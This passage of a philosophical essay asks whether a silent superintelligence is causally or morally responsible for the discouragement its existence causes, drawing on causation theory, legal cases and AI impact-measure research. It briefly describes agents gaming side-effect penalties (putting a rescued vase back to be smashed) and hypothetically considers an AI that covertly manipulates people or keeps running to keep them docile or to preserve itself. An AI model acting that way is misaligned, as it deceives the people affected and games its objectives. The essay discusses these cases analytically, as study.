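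Halpern and Hitchcock built this idea into the formal theory by ranking possible worlds from more to less normal. Causation then comes in degrees, and a factor is more of a cause if changing it prevents the outcome in a more normal world. Two people can accept every equation in the model and still disagree about the cause if they rank the worlds differently.

Such judgments could also change with time. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, discusses a formula by Icard and colleagues for how strongly people will rate a factor as a cause. When an outcome needs both C and D, and both are present, the strength of C is

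1 − Pr(C) + Pr(C) × Pr(D)

where Pr is how often a factor is present in similar situations. Suppose 1 percent of comparable societies live near a superintelligence and 90 percent care a great deal about being the best. The formula gives S's existence a strength of 0.999 and the human standard only 0.109. Now suppose that superintelligences become common and 99 percent of societies live near one. S's strength falls to 0.901, while the standard's rises to 0.991.

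S and the graduates are the same in both calculations, but people would switch from naming S as the cause to naming human pride. Woodward also cites an experiment in which people did not count a factor as a cause if it was always present. The graduates' great-grandchildren, who will have always lived with S, may likewise see it as a background condition, like oxygen, rather than a cause.

Picking out one cause is still useful because, as Hitchcock and Knobe argue, it directs attention to what we should change. A student who fails an exam after drinking too much might also have passed if a lion had eaten the teacher, but only the drinking is worth thinking about. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) similarly argues that a speaker should mention the cause that most helps the listener. If a fire needed two things, that is the rarer one, and if either would have been enough,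 it is the more common one.

Whether it is useful to call S "the cause" may therefore depend on who is asking. A country deciding whether to build its own superintelligence would find it useful, because it needs to know what S's existence did to its neighbour. It would not help a head teacher in the region, who cannot remove S or make her pupils forget it but may be able to change what they admire.

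### A standing fact or an event

Some people will feel that S's existence is the wrong kind of thing to be a cause because, unlike the builders' switching S on, it didn't happen on a particular day.

Ordinary speech is less strict about what can be a cause. Halpern's examples of causes include a car's faulty brakes and a man's thirty years of heavy smoking. The egalitarian view that Bebb and Beebee describe allows facts and states of affairs to be causes, as well as events. The definition in *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) applies to logical formulas, which can describe a lasting state as easily as an event. Nothing in these accounts rules out "S exists" as a cause.

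The distinction still matters, because S's existence at different times has different effects. Suppose S had shut itself down at the end of the second year and nobody had found out. The fifth year's graduates would still have believed in it, and 140 of every 1,000 would still have chosen research. S's existence in the fifth year is therefore not a but-for cause of that year's figure. Holding other variables fixed does not make it an actual cause either, because an inactive S gives no sign of whether it is still running.

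S's existence on the day of the announcement was a cause of the loss, since honest builders would not have announced a mind that did not exist. The causes are therefore mostly past actions of the builders, who switched S on and told everyone about it. How much responsibility they bear is a separate question. If outsiders check on S every month and publish what they find, its present existence becomes a cause again, but only through their reports.

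### Choosing the baseline

The but-for test shows whether something made a difference. To say how large the difference was, we need a baseline, the alternative situation with which we compare the actual one:

effect = actual figure − figure in the baseline

The actual figure is always 140. The effect depends entirely on the world we compare it with.

| Baseline | Research careers per 1,000 graduates | Effect |
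|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds S | 200 | −60 |
| S exists, but nobody knows | 200 | −60 |
| People believe in S because of a hoax | 140 | 0 |
| S exists, and people know about it, but it does nothing | 140 | 0 |

Both sides calculate the superintelligence's effect correctly, but they use different baselines. People who complain about it compare the region with a world without the superintelligence. Its defenders compare the region with a world where it exists but does nothing, and since it did nothing, they find no difference.

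In the table, adding a secret S to a world without S changes nothing, and the loss of all 60 researchers occurs when S becomes known. The actual S is the same as a known S that does nothing, so there is no further change between those two cases. The complaint would therefore be more accurate if it said that the region lost 60 researchers because people knew about S.

Comparing the region with its own past can misstate the effect of having S, even though the past figure of 200 was counted. If the figure would have fallen to 185 without S, the comparison would give −60, when the effect of having S was only −45.

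Each side will prefer the baseline that helps it, so it is better to choose one before anyone knows the result. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) does this in a scheme for insuring AI agents. The price of an action depends on how much it changes things compared with a default in which the agent does nothing (a "no-op"). The contract fixes this default in advance, so the agent's operator cannot pick a convenient one after seeing the price. The scheme does not charge for private deliberation. S and the region could have written a baseline into their promise in the same way, which would have settled whether to read the promise narrowly or widely.

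### How AI researchers measure impact

AI researchers met this problem when they tried to design systems that would do a job without disrupting everything else. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving a system the goal

U = u − μR

Here u is the system's success at its task, R is its impact on the world and μ is how heavily the impact counts. R measures how the world differs from one in which nobody ever successfully turned the system on. In this thought experiment, the start signal travels along an unreliable wire and has a tiny chance of failing. In one version, R is the largest difference that the signal's arrival makes to the probabilities of a great many measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or closing prices in Shanghai.

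If research careers were among the measurements, a system that everyone could see running would get a penalty for discouraging people. Armstrong and Levinstein noticed this kind of problem and suggested sealing the system in a box so that people could not tell whether it was on. Any visible impact would then come from its decisions instead of its "mere existence".

The box removes the awareness-only effect from the calculation but does not necessarily protect anyone's morale. People outside know that the signal almost always gets through, so they will assume that the system is running even when the signal fails. They are equally discouraged whether or not the signal gets through, so the measured impact is zero.

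*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) used a different baseline, in which the system is present but takes no action. By that measure an inactive S has no impact. The paper also showed how a badly chosen baseline can encourage a system to meddle. In one simulated example, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. A system penalized for any change from the starting state takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it would be irreversible.

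In another example, the system earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. If the baseline is a world where the system never acted, the vase breaks in that world, so the system has a reason to collect its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. To avoid this, Krakovna and colleagues compared each action with doing nothing at that moment, and took account of delayed effects.

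Penalising S for the region's lost morale could give it a reason to interfere. If the penalty were measured against the old figure of 200, S would have a reason to stop graduates from drifting into music or carpentry, even if they would have done so anyway. If it were measured against a world without S, S would have a reason to covertly coax the missing 60 back. Either would be much clearer interference than anything S has done, which is a good reason not to train a system on these baselines. They may still be right for deciding what S caused, because a baseline can measure a loss accurately and still be a bad training target.

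Much work since 2025 also compares acting with not acting. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the moment-by-moment baseline, partly because doing nothing then never incurs a penalty. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm of an AI's decision by how much better off people would have been under a default decision, so if S's default is to do nothing, doing nothing harms nobody. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking an AI to predict events on the assumption that its output has no influence, for instance because someone deletes the output immediately. Under that assumption the AI still exists, and people can still know about it.

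Experiments can leave out awareness in a similar way. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested an AI's influence on 10,101 people in three countries. Some discussed a topic with the AI, while a control group read fixed information cards. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of a conversation, but both groups already knew about AI. If that knowledge has made both groups less confident, comparing them will not show it.

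*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades AI agents by their causal impact, and the lowest grade is for agents that can only observe. S ranks higher because it could act if it chose. But a superintelligence that could only observe would discourage graduates just as much, as long as they knew how intelligent it was.

A baseline without the AI has also returned. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, start from the state of the world when an AI becomes available and ask how valuable the future would be if nobody deployed it. They call this the baseline value, V∅. They also define an orthogonal value, V⊥, for a future that has nothing to do with what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, it might be a world of random blocks where a city used to stand. An AI's performance V is η-catastrophic, for a number η between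 0 and 1, if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

Suppose, very crudely, that people valued only research careers and that the orthogonal value were zero. If people first heard of S when the builders deployed it, the baseline value would be 200, and the fall to 140 would be 0.3-catastrophic. If the builders had announced S years earlier and people had already lost heart, the baseline value would be 140, and deploying S would have made nothing worse. The same 60 researchers are missing in both cases, so even with a baseline that leaves out the AI, whether their loss counts can depend on when the comparison starts.

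### Counting only what S does

We can also keep the world without S as the baseline but count only the effects S has on the region through chosen causal paths. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, showed how to define such effects in a causal model. We change the cause along the chosen paths and leave it unchanged along the others. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) applied the idea to AI in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*.

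To do this for S, the model needs a variable D for the number of research careers that S's own actions add or remove per 1,000 graduates. If N is the number of research careers, then

N = 200 − (60 × K × B) + D

S is inactive, so D is 0. N is 200 in a world without S and 140 in the actual world, so the total effect of S's existence is −60. To isolate the effect through S's actions, we set D to the value it has when S exists and keep the announcement as it would have been without S. Nobody then knows about S, so K is 0 and N stays at 200. The effect through S's actions is therefore zero, and the whole loss comes through the announcement.

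S's promise is a possible exception. Some people may have coped with the news that S existed and lost heart only when they heard that it had decided to leave humanity alone, which they found condescending. Their loss would result from something S did, though it would not be an awareness-only effect.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) measures how much of an action's effect passes through other decision-makers' choices, and *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) separates that part from the part that passes through the surroundings. In the region, the whole loss passes through people's choices, first the builders' and then the graduates'. But both methods measure the effects of an action, and S's existence isn't an action.

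An obvious objection is that this settles the dispute by stipulation. If we count only what passes through S's actions, an inactive S scores zero whatever happens to the region, and we can't derive which paths to count from the mathematics. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a study of AI models that imitate people, makes this choice explicit in a written specification that labels some causal paths as admissible and others as forbidden. The test then applies those labels. S's critics could write their own specification to include the path through people's knowledge.

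Farquhar and colleagues' work gives the critics some support. To stop systems such as content recommenders from manipulating what people like or believe, they excluded from the system's goal any effects that come about through changes in people's preferences. This takes away the reason to manipulate, but they warn that the system may still change preferences as a side effect. The method is safe only for things that are stable, meaning that they are unlikely to be damaged by accident. The region's morale is not stable in this sense, since it fell without S trying to do anything.

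Part of the reply comes from Woodward, who points out that a total effect and an effect along one path answer different questions. Once someone has chosen the question, the answer is objective. Having S changed the region by −60, while S's actions changed it by zero. Both claims are true, but the second could turn out to be false. If S had secretly talked 10 of every 1,000 graduates out of research, D would be −10 whichever definition we chose. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that path-specific effects that unfold over several steps generally cannot be worked out from experiments, so this would be difficult to check in practice.

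The remaining question is whether a charge of interference covers only the superintelligence's actions or everything that follows from having it. The best reason to limit the charge to actions is that the broader reading has an implication few people would accept. Suppose an amateur pianist stops playing because a great pianist has moved to his small town. If influencing someone just by being known were interference, the great pianist would have interfered with the amateur, and so would any great pianist he had only read about and been discouraged by. Most people would reject that conclusion, even if they felt sorry for the amateur.

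The critics could answer that S, unlike the pianist, can switch itself off, so staying on is something it does. But if S switched itself off in secret, nobody's ambition would recover. It would have to tell people, which would mean sending a message into the region. Even then, they would remember that such a mind is possible and that somebody could build another.

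## When the effect passes through people's own judgment

Someone can agree that S's existence caused the lost careers and still deny that S is responsible for them. The graduates heard about S, thought about it and decided what to do with their lives, and a decision like that often changes who is responsible for the result.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that courts in the English-speaking world usually decide causation in two steps. They first apply the but-for test, which S's existence passes. They then ask whether the defendant was also a "proximate" cause, which roughly means one connected closely enough to the harm to justify liability. The second step is much harder, partly because lawyers don't agree on a definition of "proximate".

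### Hart and Honoré on intervening acts

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave an influential account of the second step in a 1959 book, also called *Causation in the Law*. On their view, a cause must at least be a necessary condition of the harm, but most necessary conditions are only background. Free, informed, voluntary human actions and abnormal coincidences of natural events do count as causes, unless another free action or abnormal event comes between them and the harm.

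The book gives the reason in a passage that Steward (2014) quotes in *Causing Things and Doing Things*. We hold people responsible most readily when we can say "He did it", as when a man bends or breaks something with his hands. "He caused a fire" extends the same idea to a more distant effect, one that needs only normal conditions to follow from what he did. If the fire also needed a stranger to pour petrol on it, the comparison with "He did it" fails.

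The House of Lords applied this strictly in a case about heroin. According to the Inner Temple Library's *Regina v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the judges held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely takes the drug and dies. Criminal guilt is narrower than moral responsibility, but if a man who prepares a syringe is not held responsible for the death, it is hard to see why S should be held responsible for a change of career.

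The earlier actor still contributes to the outcome. John Gardner's *Causation in the Law*, a draft encyclopedia entry, describes a stabbed man who drowns because a bridge collapses under his ambulance. The stabbing put him in the ambulance, yet a court is unlikely to hold the attacker responsible for the drowning. Gardner suggests that courts are partly deciding which risks a wrongdoer must bear, and that people bear more of the risk of what others do when they gave them a reason to do it than when they gave them only an opportunity. For example, a burglar gives the investigating police officer an opportunity to steal the victim's wallet, but not a reason to steal it.

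Hart and Honoré also treated giving someone a reason as a distinct kind of causal connection. A man who pays an assassin can't excuse himself by saying the assassin chose freely. S's position therefore depends on whether it gave the graduates a reason to give up.

### Whether a silent mind gives anyone a reason

In *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011), the philosopher David Enoch distinguishes three ways of giving reasons. The first is to point out a reason that already exists, as when a passer-by tells a driver that her tyre is flat. The second is to change the circumstances so that an existing reason comes into play, as when a shop halves the price of umbrellas for people who wanted a cheap one. The third, "robust" reason-giving, seems to happen when a friend gives you a reason to read a draft by asking you to, and it depends on what the friend intends by asking. According to Jotwell, a site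 where legal scholars review recent work, Enoch found that even requests seem to work by triggering reasons people already had, such as a reason to help friends who ask.

S made no request, and it was the people who announced S who pointed out its existence. S itself can only have triggered reasons that people already had. Suppose a graduate has always believed that she has no reason to do something if another mind can do it far better. S's existence makes that belief apply. But a drought can trigger a farmer's reason to sell his cattle, and nobody blames the drought. Blame makes sense when somebody changed the circumstances, and in this case the builders did.

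The promise is an exception because S communicated it. It gave people a reason to plan without fear of invasion, and to train more chemists rather than wait for S's help. Apart from the promise, people draw their own conclusions from S's existence, some more soundly than others.

### Three discouraged graduates

Ruth wanted above all to be the first to understand how life began. She concludes that S may well have worked it out already, finds no flaw in that thought, and becomes a schoolteacher. Daniel leaves too, because he believes that S has solved every problem in chemistry and will soon publish the answers. S has published nothing and never said it would. After the news, Helen starts checking her results four times instead of twice, stops speaking in seminars, and lets her contract run out without ever deciding to leave. If a friend asks about S, she says she hardly thinks about it.

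Suppose all 60 missing researchers per 1,000 graduates were like Ruth. She knew the relevant facts, nobody pressured her, and she reasoned well. On Hart and Honoré's account, her decision is a clear intervening act, so the responsibility for leaving is hers. That doesn't mean she did anything wrong, and her decision may have been sensible even though the region lost a researcher.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in English criminal law, adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's principle that the more expectable a reaction is, whether voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the causal connection. Feinberg compared a stimulus to the pull on a trigger. If a slight pull is enough, the explanation lies mostly in the person who reacts, but if it takes a very strong one, the act belongs partly to whoever supplied the stimulus. On this view, Ruth's good reasons count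 in favour of holding somebody else responsible, because anyone with her aims might have done the same.

The article tests this on the case of a woman who threw acid over her former lover. He endured constant pain and worsening disability while he had hope of improvement. When doctors ruled that out, he requested and received lawful euthanasia in Belgium. His choice was deliberate and informed, yet the article argues that his death was at least as much his attacker's doing as his own. The Court of Appeal let the murder charge go to the jury, which convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

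The news about S was a far weaker stimulus, and most would-be researchers carried on. Ruth's wish to be first must therefore explain much of her choice, although 30 percent of people share her reaction, so it is hardly abnormal. Under Feinberg's principle, she would probably bear most of the responsibility, but not all of it.

Now suppose the 60 were like Daniel. His choice was free but not well informed, so Hart and Honoré's formula has the odd consequence that the less he understood the facts, the less his decision breaks the causal chain. It seems more sensible to ask where his mistake came from. If the builders advertised S as the end of human science, they misled him and should answer for it. If the announcement was accurate and he read only the headline, the fault is mostly his, and S told him nothing false in either case.

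Helen's case is the strongest one for holding somebody else responsible, because she made no decision between hearing the news and losing confidence. Her unusual sensitivity is no defence either. In law, wrongdoers must take their victims as they find them, so a man who hits someone with an abnormally thin skull is responsible if the blow kills him. But that rule applies only where there was a wrongful act, and S has only gone on running, whereas the builders and announcers at least did something.

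Courts sometimes excuse a person whose presence was a but-for cause of harm, even when nobody later chose freely to cause it. In Hughes, another case in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, an unlicensed and uninsured man was driving carefully when an overtired driver, high on heroin, swerved into his path and died. The crash could not have happened if the unlicensed man had stayed at home. The UK Supreme Court held that he had not caused the death, because the offence required something open to proper criticism in the way he drove. He should not have been on the road, which makes his position in one respect worse than S's. The judges were interpreting one offence, but their reasoning suggests that Helen needs to find some fault in how S has behaved.

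### The reply that nobody chooses to lose heart

S's critics could say that Ruth is much like Helen. People can't decide to feel hopeful, and Ruth's argument about the origin of life may be a respectable explanation she found for a mood she already had.

This argument has some merit. The victim in the heroin case was an addict who craved his next dose, and *Novus Actus and Beyond* remarks that it is strange to treat him as a model of free choice. If courts required more freedom than he had, fewer choices would break the chain of causation. In another case, Blaue, the attacker remained responsible for the death of a victim who refused a blood transfusion for religious reasons. The article suggests that the cases may differ because the victim in Blaue had to respond somehow to an attack, whereas nobody forced the addict to inject. The graduates fall between the two, since they couldn't avoid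 hearing about S but could have carried on with their work.

The reply also does not distinguish a feeling from a decision. Ruth chose to resign, although she did not choose to feel gloomy. The game designers who lost some pride after seeing an AI's work continued to design well.

Even if the graduates were not fully free, S would not necessarily be responsible. Honoré (1998) argued in *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance* that people can be responsible for what they do and also be victims of circumstance. Circumstances such as upbringing or temperament help explain what people do, but are "responsible" only as a short circuit is responsible for a fire, and nobody can call them to account. S is an agent, so in principle somebody could ask it to explain itself. But an agent can also be just one of another person's circumstances, as the great pianist is for the amateur.

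Honoré thought it is generally better to treat people as responsible for what they do, partly because this gives them a sense of who they are. His point is especially strong in the region. If a counsellor told Ruth that S had in effect made her decision for her, he would be encouraging the distrust of her own judgment that counts as morale harm.

### The builders, the announcers and the universities

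The builders switched S on and could expect the news to travel, so they can't say that they did nothing. Honoré defends a wide sense of responsibility, in which people can be responsible for an outcome without being to blame for it. A man who unavoidably trips someone owes her an apology and a hand up. The builders might similarly owe the region some help, such as money for research posts, even if they had no way of knowing that graduates would lose heart.

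Blame would also depend on whether the builders could have foreseen the harm, because a foreseeable harm gives people a reason not to act. Writers had speculated about this kind of discouragement since at least the 1950s, but the evidence was thin and mixed. The builders could therefore have foreseen that some people would be discouraged, but probably not how many.

The builders might say that the graduates' later choices relieve them of responsibility. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) discusses a similar defence of the physicists who developed the atomic bomb. President Truman decided to use it, and many of the physicists had joined the project because they feared that Hitler would get one first. Bostrom does not give a verdict on them, but he says that researchers today, who know this history, would be negligent if they worked as though nothing very bad could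 come of their work. Richard Feynman, one of the physicists, thought he had been right to join but wrong not to reconsider once it was clear that Germany could be defeated without the bomb. There may also have been times when the builders of S should have reconsidered their work.

Bostrom's main subject, information hazards, is closer to the announcers' situation. These are risks of harm from spreading true information, and several of his types fit the region. News can disappoint people or change their whole attitude to life. It can also remove a useful bias. Bostrom suggests that society may benefit when young academics overestimate their chances, because more of them enter the field. If Ruth was never likely to make a great discovery, the news about S may have ended an illusion that was good for the region, and it is hard to say that anyone wronged her by ending it.

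Bostrom's example of a dying mother whose only son has been killed in a war helps show whether the harm should be attributed to the announcement or to S. She spends her last days in despair if the letter reporting his death comes quickly, but dies in peace if it comes late. The death and the news are separate harms, and whoever delivers the letter is certainly not responsible for the death. Nothing in the region corresponds to the son's death, because its whole loss comes from people finding out about S.

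But Bostrom adds that when people are bound to hear bad news eventually, their disappointment is in a sense already "committed" once the bad event occurs. A superintelligence would be very hard to keep secret for decades. If the news was going to get out anyway, the announcers chose only its date and wording, and the builders had already committed the region to most of its discouragement.

The announcers also had good reason to speak, because people who live beside something as powerful as S need to know about it to govern themselves sensibly. The announcers are therefore mainly responsible for how they told people. They could have explained that S would not be curing any diseases, so the region would need its chemists as much as before. That would have helped Daniel but not Ruth, who already understood S.

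The people who run Ruth's university may be best placed to help her, because they influence how researchers there measure their worth. Suppose the university gives permanent posts only to researchers who are the first anywhere to discover something. With S nearby, no one can prove they were first any more. The university could instead reward discoveries that are new to the region. If it keeps the old rule year after year, knowing how the rule affects people like Ruth, it adds to the loss, and does so much closer in time to it than the builders did.

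### A measure of blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a way to put numbers on such judgments. Let P(a) be the probability of a bad outcome if an agent does a, and let c(a) be the expected cost of doing a. The agent's blameworthiness for doing a when it could have done a′ is

max(0, P(a) − P(a′)) × (N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))) / N

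The first part is how much the alternative would have lowered the probability of the outcome. The second is a discount for its extra cost. N must be greater than the cost of every option, and a larger N makes cost matter less. We do this calculation for each alternative, and the highest result is the agent's degree of blameworthiness, between 0 and 1.

The discount is there for cases like Bob's. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, so he did nothing and Tom died. Saving Tom would have lowered the probability of Tom's death from 1 to 0, but people don't usually blame Bob.

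For S, the outcome is that a given would-be researcher becomes discouraged. The probability of this while S stays where it is is 60 out of 200, or 0.30, and S loses nothing by staying. The other numbers are invented.

| What S could do instead | Probability of losing heart | Cost to S | Blame if N = 100 | Blame if N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move much further away | 0.27 | 20 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
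| Shut down for good in secret | 0.30 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Shut down for good while outside inspectors watch | 0.15 | 90 | 0.015 | 0.137 |

In the first row, for example, the probability falls by 0.03 and the discount is 80/100, which gives 0.024. That is the highest figure when N is 100, so it is S's blameworthiness score. When N is 1,000, the public shutdown has the highest figure, 0.137, so S's score is almost six times as high, although nothing about S or the region has changed. The formula can't determine how much S should sacrifice for its neighbours' morale, because choosing N already requires an answer to that question. The cost of 90 is also a guess. If S does not mind being switched off, the true cost may be very low.

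Adding another option gives a stranger result. Suppose one encouraging message from S would lower the probability to 0.05, at a cost of 10. With N at 100, the score is 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.225. S would then deserve far more blame for keeping its promise than for staying nearby. To avoid this, we have to count breaking the promise as a heavy cost or remove the message from the list of options. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that what counts as a cost depends partly on whoever builds the model.

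S also can't easily plead ignorance. The measure need not use the probabilities the agent believed. A lazy doctor who never read a drug's warning should be judged by the probabilities he would have had if he had read it. S presumably understood its neighbours well enough to predict what would happen, so 0.30 is a fair figure for S. The builders knew less. If the evidence available to them supported a probability of 0.10, and not building S would have cost them 40, their score is 0.06. If the university could lower the probability from 0.30 to 0.18 by changing its rule, at a cost of 10, its score is 0.108.

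The university's score does not reduce anyone else's, because the scores are not shares of a fixed total. Similarly, being paid to kill someone does not make an assassin less responsible for the killing.

The builders might reply that a rival laboratory would have built a superintelligence anyway. If so, not building S would have changed nothing, and their score falls to zero. The rival could say the same about the builders. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner address this problem using the example of fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. Each has little individual blame for the collapse of the stock, but together they could have prevented it, so their collective blame is close to 1. By the same reasoning, the laboratories may be blameworthy as a group even though neither is on its own. The paper leaves how to divide that blame between them to further research.

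The measure also doesn't depend on how people come to lose heart. If Ruth, Daniel and Helen each had a 0.30 chance of losing heart, S would have the same score for all of them. Hart and Honoré thought that a free and informed decision like Ruth's makes an important difference, and anyone who agrees with them will have to add that distinction to the formula or apply it afterwards.

### How manipulation differs

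In the English case of Field, a man secretly drugged his victim for months to make him believe he was losing his mind, hoping to drive him to suicide. When that failed, he encouraged the victim to drink large amounts of whisky, and the victim died from the alcohol and a sedative. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, reasoning that the victim's decision to drink was not free and informed because he did not know that his companion wanted him dead.

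*Novus Actus and Beyond* finds this reasoning weak, because the victim knew that he was drinking whisky. It gives more weight to the long campaign that had destroyed his trust in his own mind, and to the defendant's intention to kill him. The victim's loss of self-trust resembles Helen's, but somebody caused his by drugging and deceiving him, and then exploited the resulting weakness. Gardner notes that criminal courts may treat people who have been hypnotised, drugged or deceived as "innocent agents". The manipulator is then as directly responsible as if he had used a mechanical trap.

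S has not tampered with anyone's judgment. Ruth reasoned from true facts, and nobody chose those facts to mislead her. If S had planted false proofs in the region's journals to make chemists doubt themselves, it would have manipulated them and broken its promise.

The case is harder if S stays just as silent but keeps running partly because it wants people to be discouraged and docile. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. If S would switch itself off as soon as people stopped losing heart, it intends their discouragement. Intention often extends responsibility, and lawyers have a saying that intended consequences are never too remote.

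Wishing for a harm is not enough to make someone responsible for it, though. Suppose a man suggests a cruise to his rich uncle in the hope that the ship will sink, and it does. *Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that he is not responsible for the death, because recommending a holiday is not a realistic way to kill someone. S can't use that excuse if it knows that its presence will discourage 30 percent of would-be researchers. If S stayed in order to discourage them, it would be exploiting its neighbours' judgment even though it never deceived them, and they would have a much better complaint against it. They could not discover this motive by watching S, because S would behave exactly as it would if its motive were innocent. They would need other evidence, such as the builders' records of what they had trained S to want.

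## Doing harm, allowing harm and merely being there

Suppose S keeps running for innocent reasons that have nothing to do with the region. Its neighbours might still complain that it harmed them, and S might answer that it only failed to prevent a harm. Many people think this answer, if true, would make a great difference.

Philippa Foot's *Killing and Letting Die* illustrates the difference between doing and allowing harm with two rescues. In both, a jeep is hurrying to save five people from the tide. In the first, the rescuers hear of a man in danger elsewhere and leave him to die because they don't have time to save everyone. In the second, a man is trapped on the narrow road, and they can reach the five only by driving over him. One person would die and five would live either way, but most people would accept leaving the distant man and condemn running over the trapped one.

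The principle behind this judgment is the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. Foot bases the doctrine on rights. She argues that people have rights against interference and sometimes also rights to goods or services, and that interfering with someone is typically harder to justify than withholding help. She adds that interference implies breaking into an existing sequence of events and starting a new one. If she is right, the charge against S depends on whether S started a new sequence of events.

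### Starting a sequence and letting one run

On Foot's account, people do harm when they start the sequence that leads to it, as a poisoner does, or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm when they fail to stop such a sequence, as someone who ignores a drowning man does, or when they remove something that was holding it back.

In the region, the sequence began when the builders switched S on. They announced it, graduates heard the news, and 60 of every 1,000 gave up research. S did not build itself, so it did not start this sequence. S doesn't seem to keep the sequence going either, because graduates would go on losing heart even if S secretly shut down. That leaves S's failure to stop the sequence, which is a way of allowing harm.

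Foot often describes an allowed harm as something already under way, but nobody was losing heart over S before it existed. Woollard (2024) argues in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* that timing cannot be what matters. She discusses a man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace but one day rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. The man only allowed the death, even though it seems odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger. Woollard concludes that the sequence leading to the harm must be "appropriately independent" of the agent's behaviour, and points out that Foot never explained what this means.

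S is an awkward case for this version. S does nothing in the region, so the graduates' discouragement doesn't depend on its behaviour there, but it does depend on S itself, because S's abilities discourage them. The furnace has no such connection with the helpful man, since anyone with a can of fuel could have taken his place.

Foot's verdict might also change if outsiders inspected S every month and reported that it was still running. Some graduates would then return if S shut down, so S would arguably be sustaining their discouragement by continuing to run.

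### Actions, inactions and agents who never existed

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, also defends the doctrine but draws the line differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he holds that people do harm when their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allow harm when that contribution is an inaction. S's most direct contribution seems to be that it does nothing to encourage people, so on his view it allows the harm.

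Quinn made an exception that might count against S. A passenger sees someone tied to the track ahead of his train. He could stop the train but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thought that this passenger kills the person, since he acts through the train. A passenger who had some other reason for not stopping it, and wouldn't have minded if somebody else had, would only let the person die. Similarly, S looks worse if it keeps its computers running because it wants to go on existing than if it would not mind being switched off. But stopping the train would save the person on the track, whereas nobody in the region would recover if S's computers stopped unnoticed, so the comparison works at most when inspectors are watching.

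A simpler test is whether the harm would have happened if the agent had never existed. S fails it, because the loss would not have happened without S. But Kagan (1989) gives a counterexample in *The limits of morality*. A king's younger son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the new king, for food. The brother refuses, and the young man starves. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and eaten well, but the elder clearly let him die and did not kill him.

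Similarly, the graduates would be better off if S did not exist, but this does not show that S has done anything to them.

The philosopher Alan Donagan asked instead what would have happened if the agent had been unable to act, perhaps because he was asleep. If S had been unconscious for all five years and nobody had found out, just as many graduates would have given up, so on this test S allowed the loss. The two tests usually give the same result for people, but they give different results for S because the graduates are reacting to what S is rather than to anything it decides.

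### Bennett's test

In *Morality and Consequences* (1980), Jonathan Bennett wanted a test that did not rely on intuitions about what counts as an action. He asks us to imagine a square in which each point is one completely specific way the agent could have moved at the time. A line separates the movements that would have led to the outcome from those that would not. The outcome happened because of what the agent did if the movements that lead to it fill only a tiny part of the square, and because of what the agent did not do if they fill nearly all of it.

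Suppose a vehicle is rolling towards a cliff, and John kicks away a rock that would have stopped it. Very few of the movements open to him would have led to the vehicle's destruction, so his part in it is positive. If instead the rock is lying beside the track and John fails to put it in the way, his part is negative, because the vehicle would also have gone over the cliff if he had done almost anything else.

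Both sides of the line contain infinitely many points, so we can't compare the sides by counting. Bennett compares them by how specific the descriptions are. With the same margins of error, "drifting north-east at 5 miles an hour" is as specific as "drifting south-west at 7", so the two get equal areas. He then pairs every movement that would dislodge the rock with a near miss, such as the same kick in a slightly different direction. The near misses take up as much of the square as the movements that would dislodge the rock, and they are only a small fraction of the movements that would leave it in place.

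S has no body, so the test needs a substitute for movement. Suppose S can affect the region only by sending it a message of 1,000 binary digits, each a 0 or a 1. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, all equally specific, and we can add silence as one more option. Suppose, generously, that 2⁶⁰⁰ of the messages would restore the graduates' ambition. Their share of the square is

2⁶⁰⁰ / 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰⁰

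or about 1 in 10¹²⁰. Nearly all the others are gibberish, which would comfort nobody. Almost anything S could have done would have left people at least as discouraged, so its part in the loss is negative. In everyday terms, S allowed it.

The result can change if S could easily have gone unnoticed. Suppose the builders had kept S secret, and satellites could detect it only by its heat. Its computers run at one of ten power levels each hour, which allows 10²⁴ different patterns in a day. Only a full day at top power would distinguish S from an ordinary data centre. If S runs at top power all day and is discovered, it has picked the only pattern that would expose it, so its part in both the discovery and the discouragement that follows is positive. But if only one other pattern would have kept S hidden, the same day at top power would count as allowing the discovery.

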